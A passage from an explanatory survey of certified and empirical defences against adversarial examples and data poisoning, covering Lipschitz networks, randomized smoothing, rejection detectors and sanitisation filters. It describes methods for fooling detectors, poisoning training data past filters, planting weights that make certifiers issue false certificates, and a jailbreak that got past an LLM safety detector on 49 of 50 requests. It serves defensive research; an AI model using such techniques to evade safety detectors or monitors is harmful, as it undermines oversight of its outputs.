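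Computing $L$ exactly for a trained network is NP-hard, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. The product can be far too large, though. Twenty layers that each stretch by up to 1.5 give a bound of about 3,300, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore usually build every layer with a constant of at most 1.

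They can do this by adding a penalty to the loss, as in regularisation, but the penalty only brings the layer close to the limit. They can also have training adjust a set of unconstrained numbers and compute the weight matrix from them with a formula whose result always satisfies the limit. Many of these formulas produce orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A layer that shrinks vectors would also satisfy the limit, but it would shrink the margins too.

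Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with orthogonal matrices and keep them orthogonal throughout training. Most vision networks combine information from neighbouring parts of an image using convolutions, which take weighted sums of nearby values. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the edges of the image joined up, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign, so their network uses plain shifts. This design let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

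Training must also produce large margins, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero. Some designers use a hinge loss, $\max(0, \sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon - M)$, where $M$ is now the true class's score minus the highest other score. This loss penalises every example that is not certified for its true class at radius $\epsilon$.

The method doesn't yet suit transformers, the design behind most language models. Their attention layers average information from different parts of the input, using weights that depend on the input. When the input's values are large, a small change can shift those weights sharply and greatly alter the output. This sensitivity has no upper limit, so no finite $L$ exists. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a finite $L$, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

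### Passing intervals through a network

A Lipschitz constant describes the whole network, so it can understate how robust the network is at a particular input. Interval bound propagation analyzes one input at a time. It starts with the range of values the attacker can give each feature and computes, layer by layer, the range of each neuron's output.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, whose score is:

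$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 0.5$$

A positive score means "malicious". For the input $(1, 0)$ the score is $1 + 1 - 0.5 = 1.5$. Suppose the attacker can change each input by up to 0.25. The calculation runs as follows:

1. $x_1$ lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and $x_2$ between −0.25 and 0.25.
2. $x_1 + x_2$ lies between $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ and $1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5$, and so does $x_1 - x_2$.
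3. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so both neurons give between 0.5 and 1.5.
4. The score lies between $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and $1.5 + 1.5 - 0.5 = 2.5$.

The lowest possible score is positive, so the prediction is certified. With a budget of 0.5, each neuron's range is 0 to 2, and the bound on the score falls to −0.5. The prediction can no longer be certified, even though no attack within this budget works. The first neuron reaches 0 only when $x_2 = -0.5$, and the second only when $x_2 = 0.5$, so no single input brings both to 0. Within this budget, the two neurons always sum to $2x_1$, so the true lowest score is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

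These errors build up over many layers, so interval bounds are nearly useless for an ordinary deep network. To get useful bounds, the designer has to train the network to minimise the loss at the worst end of the calculated range. This loss is at least as high as any loss an attacker can cause, whereas adversarial training may underestimate the worst case.

Tighter methods track how each neuron depends on the inputs, so $x_2$ would cancel out in the example. Networks trained with the loose intervals have often reached higher certified accuracy, even though the tighter methods come closer to the true worst case and so should be better for training.

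Tighter methods can be harder to train with than intervals, partly because of how many of them treat ReLU. When a neuron's input $z$ can be either negative or positive, ReLU bends within the range, and these methods replace it with straight lines above and below the bend. A common rule picks either $0$ or $z$ as the lower line, whichever fits the range better. At a range of −1 to 1 the two fit equally well, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the choice, and the bound on the final score may jump. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps because it relies on small changes in the weights having small, predictable effects. The ends of an interval move smoothly as the weights change, so training can gradually shape a network whose intervals stay narrow.

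Training on bounds can also leave a network too simple for its task. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites a method with tighter bounds that typically drove many of a network's weights to exactly zero. The paper instead uses randomized smoothing, which puts no limits on the network.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a classifier $g$. To classify an input, $g$ adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel.

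Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$'s answer can't change within an $\ell_2$ radius of:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, and by symmetry $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$. If $p_A = 0.9$, $p_B = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, then:

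$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to attack among all those that give answer A on 90% of the noisy copies. This classifier is linear, with a straight boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. For 10% of the noisy copies to land beyond it, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the input, which is 0.64. If an attacker moves the input by less than 0.64, it stays on the same side, so more than half of the noisy copies still give answer A. Every other classifier with the same probabilities does at least as well. The formula can't be improved without more information about $f$, because the designer can't rule out that $f$ is this linear classifier.

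Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz method, but it limits the Lipschitz constant by adding noise rather than by building the limit into the layers. Brau and colleagues explain that applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the smoothed probability of a class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the original classifier was.

The designer can't calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so he estimates it:

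1. He classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common answer as the candidate.
2. He classifies another 100,000 noisy copies and counts how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count he computes a lower limit for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence, and he uses 1 minus the limit for $p_B$.
4. If the limit is above one half, he computes the radius. Otherwise the procedure gives no answer.

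If the candidate appears in 90% of the 100,000 copies, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a designer who certifies 10,000 images might get about ten false certificates. The designer can reduce this chance by taking more samples or accepting smaller radii.

Certifying a large radius requires many copies. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, the designer can only conclude that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. With 1,000 copies, the limit is about $2.5\sigma$. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate requires far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer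 for 12% of the images.

An attacker can exploit these refusals by moving an input to a point where the two leading answers are almost equally common, which may lie inside the certified radius. The classifier then often gives no answer because the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues suggest a variant of the theorem that would also certify a clear majority.

The classifier must also work well on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. Later researchers put a diffusion model, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses a ready-made classifier that gets 88.6% of clean ImageNet images right. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that at larger radii the diffusion model can misjudge the noise and produce images unlike those the classifier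 has learned from. Its method trains the classifier to handle these images.

### The best certified accuracies

Hu and colleagues report the highest recent figures for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The table compares their largest CIFAR-10 model with BRONet, a leading network of 2025. Both used extra training images from a generative model, and all radii are in the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
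|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 2025 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are small. At 36/255, the attacker could change one colour value by 36 on the 255-point scale, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 each. LipNeXt has over seven times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only about one percentage point higher at the two larger radii. When trained without the generated images, larger versions of LipNeXt had lower certified accuracy at those radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting.

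On ImageNet, certified accuracy is much lower:

| Classifier | $\ell_2$ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 2025 | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% |

Seven years before LipNeXt, smoothing had already achieved a much better result at a radius of 1, and later smoothing methods have improved on it. However, smoothing certificates take far longer to compute, and each has a small chance of being wrong, a risk that the theorem behind LipNeXt's certificates rules out. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet images, so their 37% is a rough figure.

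None of the CIFAR-10 results can be compared with the 73.71% robust accuracy at the top of RobustBench, which is for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255. A change of that size can have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. A certificate at 108/255 guarantees protection only against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to about 2/255. RobustBench's $\ell_2$ test isn't comparable either, because it allows changes of up to 0.5, whereas 108/255 is about 0.42.

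### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate gives no protection against changes outside the manipulation set. A small $\ell_2$ ball around a photograph of a road sign doesn't contain the same sign with a sticker on it, or the same photograph rotated by a few degrees. MalSets is certified only against added features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also remove or disguise features, but leave such attacks out of their study. All these certificates also apply to a model that has already been trained, so a guarantee against poisoned training data requires a different kind of proof.

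The designer may also choose the wrong set. Incer and colleagues assumed that an attacker can't easily remove an imported function, but they concede that he could probably find another way to do what it does. If he does, the malware gets through even though the theorem still holds. A set that is too large can force the classifier to ignore changes that matter. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text that hold for a stated number of edits, but deleting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A classifier certified against that edit must give both versions the same answer.

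Large sets can also cause more false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) measures the distance between PDF files by comparing their trees of objects, and trains for guarantees at a small distance to keep false alarms low. The guarantees therefore do not cover an attacker who makes larger changes to a file.

The software that issues the certificates may also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe a team that wrote a certifier, proved it correct with a formal verification tool, and in the process found errors in the published code of an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common procedure for estimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the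 certified radius too large.

Even the formally verified certifier assumes that the network calculates with exact numbers, while real computers round them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding can make a certificate false. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, which hardly matter in practice.

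The result changed when Murray let an attacker set the network's weights. He added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the next layer. With exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. But a computer using the usual 32-bit numbers rounds 1,000,000.02 to 1,000,000, so subtracting the million leaves 0 instead of 0.02.

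The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. Murray found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of those images. On CIFAR-10, the same method produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. Someone could deliberately publish a network altered this way, and a user who checked it with such a certifier would see nothing wrong.

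Murray's own certifier calculates how far rounding could move the network's scores and issues a certificate only if the margin is large enough to allow for that movement. It rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false. The stricter check rejected few correct certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment let him recover most of them.

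## Rejecting inputs unlike the training data

Randomised smoothing returns no prediction when the predictions for noisy copies of an input disagree. A designer can also build a classifier to reject inputs unlike anything in its training data.

An ordinary classifier has to assign a class to every input, even in regions with no training data. In the poisoning example, the one-feature spam filter had legitimate training emails with values from 1 to 3, spam from 7 to 9 and a threshold of 5. It would also accept an email with a value of −40, although no legitimate training email had a value near that. Biggio and Roli explain that training can assign such a region to any class with hardly any increase in the loss, because the loss depends only on the training examples.

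Assigning classes to regions without training data does little harm as long as new inputs resemble the old ones, because few of them land in those regions. But an attacker can deliberately move inputs there, creating what researchers call blind-spot adversarial examples. The usual remedy is class enclosure, in which the model draws a closed boundary around each class and rejects inputs that fall outside all the boundaries. For example, a spam filter could accept values from 0 to 4 as legitimate, block values from 6 to 10 as spam, and refuse to classify the rest.

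### A rejection rule for RBF SVMs

Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, enclose classes with RBF SVMs. They train one SVM per class, which scores an input with features $z$ as follows:

$$f_k(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert z - z_i \rVert_2^2} + b_k$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for training examples of class $k$ and −1 for all others. The influence of each example fades with distance, so the score of an input far from all the training data approaches the offset $b_k$. The classifier picks the class with the highest score if that score is above zero, and otherwise rejects the input. If the offsets are negative, it therefore rejects such distant inputs. A linear SVM can't enclose a class this way, because its score keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary, so the inputs least like the training data can get the highest scores.

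Suppose a class has a single training example with a weight of 2, and that $\gamma = 1$ and $b = -0.5$. The score is 1.5 at the example and falls to zero at a distance of about 1.18. If the designer lowers $b$ to −1, the score reaches zero at 0.83. An attacker's input must then be closer to the example to be accepted, but the classifier also rejects more genuine inputs, so the designer has to decide how many of those rejections to tolerate.

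### The iCub experiment

Melis and colleagues tested the rule on iCub, the humanoid robot whose vision system mistook laundry detergent for a cup. iCub learns to recognise objects that a person shows it and names. Retraining a whole deep network would take too much computing power for the robot, so it uses a network already trained on ImageNet to turn each picture into 4,096 numbers, called deep features. Only the classifier that works on these features learns the new objects.

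The data set had 28 objects, four of each of seven kinds, such as cups and plates. The researchers compared a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and an RBF SVM with rejection. They attacked all three by using gradient descent to change the pixels, with an increasing limit on the $\ell_2$ norm of the change.

The two SVMs without rejection lost accuracy at a similar rate. With rejection, accuracy fell more slowly in most of the tests. It rose when the attack could change images only slightly, so rejecting an attacked image must have counted as a correct answer. The researchers suggest that slight changes moved the images into empty parts of the feature space, where the SVM rejected them, and that larger changes moved them into a region full of training examples of another class, where the SVM accepted them as members of that class. A stricter threshold improved security considerably but made the system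 reject more unaltered images.

These results may overstate how well the defence works. The attack maximised the difference between two classes' scores, whereas rejection depends only on whether the highest score is above zero. An attacker who knew the rule could have aimed to raise the wrong class's score instead. Biggio and Roli, who also worked on the iCub experiment, later wrote more cautiously that rejection was effective only for small changes.

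### Features that resist manipulation

If an attacker alters a picture of a detergent so that it produces the same 4,096 numbers as a picture of a cup, no classifier that uses those numbers can tell the two apart, and it can reject the detergent only by rejecting the cup as well. The same problem arises with the Android malware that has the features of a harmless app. Melis and colleagues therefore distinguish weaknesses of the classifier, which the designer can fix by enclosing the classes, from weaknesses of the features, which require changing the features.

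Random changes to the training images, each with an $\ell_2$ distance of 10, moved the network's features by 0.022 on average. Adversarial changes of the same size moved them by 2.386, over a hundred times as far. The network thus placed almost identical images far apart in its feature space.

Biggio and Roli conclude that designers should choose features that are both hard to manipulate and useful for telling classes apart. For a deep network, this means retraining the deeper layers as well as the last ones. Adversarial training and limits on the Lipschitz constant both do this.

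*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses more of the information that a network computes. It trains an RBF SVM on each of several layers, feeds their scores to another RBF SVM, and rejects the input if the highest final score is too low. An image whose final features match those of a cup may still look unusual at an earlier layer. The attacker therefore has more conditions to satisfy, but if he knows all the SVMs, he can include them all in his optimisation.

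### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

A detector is any mechanism that decides whether to reject an input as adversarial. An informed attacker can search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The detector can fail this way even though its task may seem easier than classifying the attacked image correctly, since it doesn't have to work out what the image originally showed.

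Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this to ten detectors from seven papers. When a detector was a separate neural network, they combined it with the classifier into one function. If the classifier gives scores $Z_F(x)_1, \dots, Z_F(x)_N$ to its $N$ classes, and the detector's score $Z_D(x)$ is positive for inputs it considers adversarial, they added one more class with the score:

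$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 10. If the detector's score is 0.3, the extra class gets 13 and wins, so the system rejects the image. If it is −0.3, the extra class gets 7 and the classifier's answer stands. The attacker can run an ordinary attack on $G$. An attack that makes one of the original classes win has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

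The table gives the average $\ell_2$ change that four of the detectors forced white-box attackers to make.

| What the detector does | Images | Change without detector | Change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives attacked images a class of their own | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Uses a separate network on the pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Uses a separate network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
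| Measures closeness to training examples | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

The last of these, kernel density estimation, is closely related to rejection with an RBF SVM. It adds up the similarity between an input's deep features and those of the training examples in the predicted class, and rejects the input if the total is too low. On MNIST, an attacker had to change images enough that people would begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the method failed even against attackers who were unaware of it. For 80% of the images, the attacked version scored as more typical of its new class than the original did of its own. As with iCub, the attack had moved the features among those of another class.

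Another detector looked for unusual patterns in the pixels, and on MNIST it found a clear difference between natural and attacked images. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the images, which is almost always blank in natural MNIST digits but where the attacks had added faint marks. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10, natural and attacked images showed no such difference.

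The most successful detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack failed because its loss function was badly scaled for gradient descent, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then attacked many copies of the network at once, each with random parts switched off, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this took changes about five times as large as before, though people still couldn't see them.

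The attacker often didn't need the detector's parameters either. An attack on kernel density estimation on MNIST worked as well with a substitute detector as with the real one. The substitute was built from 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used.

### From detection to classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. He calls a detector robust on an input at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within $\epsilon$. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. For a possibly attacked input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works like this:

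1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and, if the detector gives a class, returns that class.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that input.

To see why this works, suppose the original input is at 0 on a number line and $\epsilon = 8$. Between −8 and 8, the detector may reject some inputs, but it gives any input it accepts the correct class. An attacker who can move the input by at most 4 moves it to 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8 for an input the detector accepts. It is sure to find one, because the detector accepts the original at 0, and any it finds has the correct class. The same argument holds for every distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Similarly,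 an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

A detector with 90% robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at that budget. He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One paper reported 75% robust accuracy against $\ell_2$ changes of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that budget. Most of the papers reported tests only against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

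The classifier in the proof is impractical because its second step searches an enormous set of images, which is intractable when the detector is a deep network. A detector could therefore be as good as its designers claim without yielding a usable robust classifier.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the limiting factor seems to be data. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so it would still be a breakthrough. Later gains from synthetic images weaken this reply a little, because such images can be produced with computation. But those gains come from computation during training, whereas Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation after training. He concedes that the question is open, so his result is best treated as a warning sign rather than a refutation of any particular detector.

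The reduction also works in reverse. A designer can turn a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector for $\epsilon$ by rejecting an input whenever the classifier assigns a different class to some other input within $\epsilon/2$. This detector also rejects unaltered inputs close to a decision boundary. Rejection roughly doubles the perturbation size a designer can defend against, at least if computation is unlimited. Results for certified methods fit this pattern, with one certified classifier reaching 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a certified detector reaching 37% at 8/255.

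### Later defences under informed attack

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) presents a practical version of the detector that rejects inputs near a boundary. It replaces the exhaustive search with ten small steps of projected gradient descent away from the input, within a radius of about 1.4/255 on CIFAR-10, and rejects the input if the predicted class changes. The researchers chose the radius so that the system rejected about 5% of the unaltered images it would have classified correctly.

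The informed attacker looks for an image that gets the same wrong class, with high confidence, before and after those steps. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, the defence failed on 42.9% when the underlying network was trained with TRADES. Rejecting low-confidence answers from a TRADES network failed on 50.0%. At 16/255, twice the budget used in training, the failure rates were 78.1% and 84.9%. The improvement is modest, and much of the underlying network's robustness already came from adversarial training.

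Chen and colleagues also object that researchers usually don't count rejecting an altered input as a failure. If a self-driving car refuses to read a speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over, so an attacker can do harm just by causing rejections. An earlier method, CCAT, failed on 72.3% of the CIFAR-10 images when rejecting altered images didn't count as a failure. When the researchers also counted rejections of images altered by up to a twentieth of the maximum allowed change, CCAT failed on every image. Their own method failed on 42.9% either way.

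Adversarial training doesn't always help a system decide when to reject an input. According to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), it can raise robust accuracy while making the network's uncertainty less reliable for identifying wrong answers.

Recent papers on detectors, such as *GraphRectify* (2026), more often include joint attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) attacks each detector through its own anomaly score, with thresholds set to reject 5% of clean images. Under these attacks, its detector separated attacked images from clean ones better when trained without the "signatures" that guide training in the full version.

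Attacks can also get past detectors built for language models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector that learns to flag unsafe text without labelled examples, and tests it against an attack that optimises text to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to LLaMA3-8B, and the detector flagged none of them. The attack was not designed to avoid the detector, and the paper claims no robustness against attacks that are.

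Ensembles can also reject suspicious inputs, but Biggio and Roli warn that a badly combined ensemble can be less secure than its members. *CARE* (2024), which tests ensembles for security applications such as malware detection, finds that an adaptive attack easily defeats simple ones. Its own ensemble, trained on adversarial examples, resisted attacks better.

A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from several layers of one network, which receives noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. It classified about 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, without any adversarial training. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that its rule for combining the predictions masked the gradient. They replaced the rule with a plain average, computed attacks on this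 easier version, and transferred them to the real defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise and ran the attack for more steps. Together, these changes reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to about 11%.

That figure comes from only 100 test images. The first evaluation also had a bug that let the attack exceed its budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error, and the 11% comes from the corrected attack.

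## Learning from training data that may be poisoned

A rejection rule compares each new input with the training data, so it helps little once an attacker has added examples to that data. Many systems learn from data that outsiders can add to. Biggio and Roli cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that imitated the people it talked to on Twitter and was shut down after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist messages. They also mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had submitted misleading files to VirusTotal so that its competitors' products would raise false alarms. Kaspersky Lab denied the accusation.

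A poisoned example has to differ from the clean data, or training on it would change nothing. Biggio and Roli therefore regard poisoned examples as outliers. They describe two defences, data sanitisation, which removes outliers before training, and robust statistics, which keeps them but uses estimators that a few bad values can't move far.

### Estimators that resist bad values

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a median, or middle value, of 3. If an attacker replaces the 5 with 500, the mean rises to 102 but the median is still 3.

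Medians would also have protected the one-feature spam filter in the earlier poisoning example. Its threshold was halfway between the averages of the legitimate emails (1, 2 and 3) and the spam (7, 8 and 9), so an attacker could move it as far as he liked with a single extreme email labelled legitimate. With medians, one such email raises the threshold from 5 to 5.25, however high its value, and two raise it to 5.5. The attacker needs a third email to move the threshold as far as he likes, and by then he has supplied half of the emails labelled legitimate.

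The attacker can still shift a median slightly, and in data with many features the slight shifts add up. Moving the median of each of 5,000 word counts by 0.01 moves the centre of the class by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.7. Researchers have designed estimators for such data and proved guarantees for them under assumptions about the clean data. But as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), this work focuses on how the error behaves as data sets grow and provides little information about the error on a particular data set.

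A designer can apply the same idea to a classifier by limiting the loss from any one example. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so a single example far on the wrong side of the boundary can dominate training. A bounded loss levels off, so moving the example even farther from the boundary doesn't increase its influence on training. However, a bounded loss isn't convex, so training can get stuck in a poor local minimum, and an attacker may be able to steer it into one.

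### What a filter can guarantee

Steinhardt and colleagues studied how much damage any attack, including one nobody had thought of, could do to a defender who uses data sanitisation. Their attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's whole procedure. He can't alter the $n$ clean examples, but he can add $\epsilon n$ of his own, where $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate. The defender discards every example outside a permitted region $F$ and trains a linear SVM on the rest.

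The region combines two rules. The sphere rule discards examples too far from the average of their class. The slab rule measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages, because that direction best separates the classes.

For any choice of weights $w$, the average loss of the trained model $\hat{w}$ on the clean data is at most:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f_w(x_i), y_i) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(f_w(x), y)$$

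The argument runs as follows:

1. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together, so the total for $\hat{w}$ is no higher than the total for $w$.
2. The attacker can't raise the total for $w$ by more than he would by placing all his examples at the one permitted point where $w$ has its highest loss. This gives the second term.
3. Losses are never negative, so the loss of $\hat{w}$ on the clean examples alone can't exceed its total.

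Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.1 on any example that passes the filter. With 30% poison, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is then at most $0.03 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. The hinge loss is at least 1 for every error, so the trained model misclassifies at most 6% of the clean examples.

The algorithm searches for the weights that give the lowest bound. At each step it finds the permitted point with the highest loss and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The points it collects form an actual attack, so the designer gets both an upper bound on the damage and an example of how much is possible.

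The certificate is approximate because it assumes that the data set is large enough for the loss on training data to match the loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. Computing it also requires the clean data, which a designer under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues intend it for comparing defences at the design stage.

They tested the filter on handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, on pictures of dogs and fish (the "Dogfish" set), and on IMDB reviews labelled as positive or negative. In the first three rows of the table, the filter uses the true class averages, which wouldn't be available in practice. In the last two, it estimates them from the poisoned data.

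| Data | Class averages | Poison added | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB reviews | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

The 4% is the worst result among the attacks tested. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish, so no attack could have done much more damage against a filter that used the true averages.

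The IMDB review dataset was vulnerable even with such a filter. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. An attacker can change many of those words while staying inside the region the filter permits.

The last two rows show what happens when the attacker can poison the filter as well as the classifier. The poisoned examples pull the class averages towards them, which rotates the slab and makes room for more harmful examples. This took a lot of poison, and at rates of up to 5% Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image sets.

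### Poison that passes the filter

A year later, the same three researchers designed attacks to get past five common filters, all of which estimate what is normal from the poisoned data (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*). Two of the filters were the sphere and slab rules. Of the other three, one removed examples far from their nearest neighbours, one removed examples that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, and one removed examples outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add at most 3%.

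An attacker can easily evade some of these filters with a group of examples that make one another look normal. The nearest-neighbour filter, for instance, measures each example's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. If the attacker adds six copies of an example, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero and looks normal, even if the group is far from everything else.

Koh and colleagues prove that concentrating the poison on a few points need not weaken an attack on SVMs or logistic regression with two classes. If the permitted region for each class is fixed and convex, copies of just two poisoned examples, one per class, can produce any model that many different ones could. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

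Crowding doesn't work against the sphere and slab rules, because 3% of the data can't move a class average very far. The attacker instead treats those rules as constraints when he solves the two-level poisoning problem by gradient steps. After each step, he moves each example the filter would reject to the nearest point it would accept.

An attack counted as successful only if it raised the error against all five filters. With 3% poison, the error of a linear SVM rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The IMDB figure isn't directly comparable with the previous year's 23%, because the filters and their thresholds differed.

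None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. On the Enron emails, the usual gradient attack, with its examples moved back into the region the filters allow but not clustered together, never raised the error above 10%. The improved version raised it above 20%. A designer who tested the filters with only the weaker attack would have underestimated the error an attacker could cause by more than half.

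Knowing the filter didn't always help the attacker, though. The improved gradient attack raised the error on Dogfish only from 1% to 8%, and had almost no effect on MNIST, as the earlier certificates had predicted for low poisoning rates. Against an attacker with full knowledge, sanitisation therefore works well when the classes form compact, widely separated groups, and badly on text with thousands of rare words.

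The attacker in these experiments had advantages that a real one might lack. He knew the test set, and his poisoned "emails" were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable message. A person would probably notice them, but the researchers were concerned with data sets too large for anyone to read.

Regularisation is an unreliable defence against poisoning. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights can make poisoning worse, even though the penalty limits the influence of each example and protects a linear classifier against evasion. A flexible model may be able to fit a few poisoned examples without changing its other predictions, whereas a heavily penalised one has to compromise between fitting them and fitting the clean data.

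### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, don't try to identify the poison. They limit how many models it can reach. Their method works like this:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides by $k$ and takes the remainder. With 250 parts, an image whose pixels add up to 300,007 goes into part 7.
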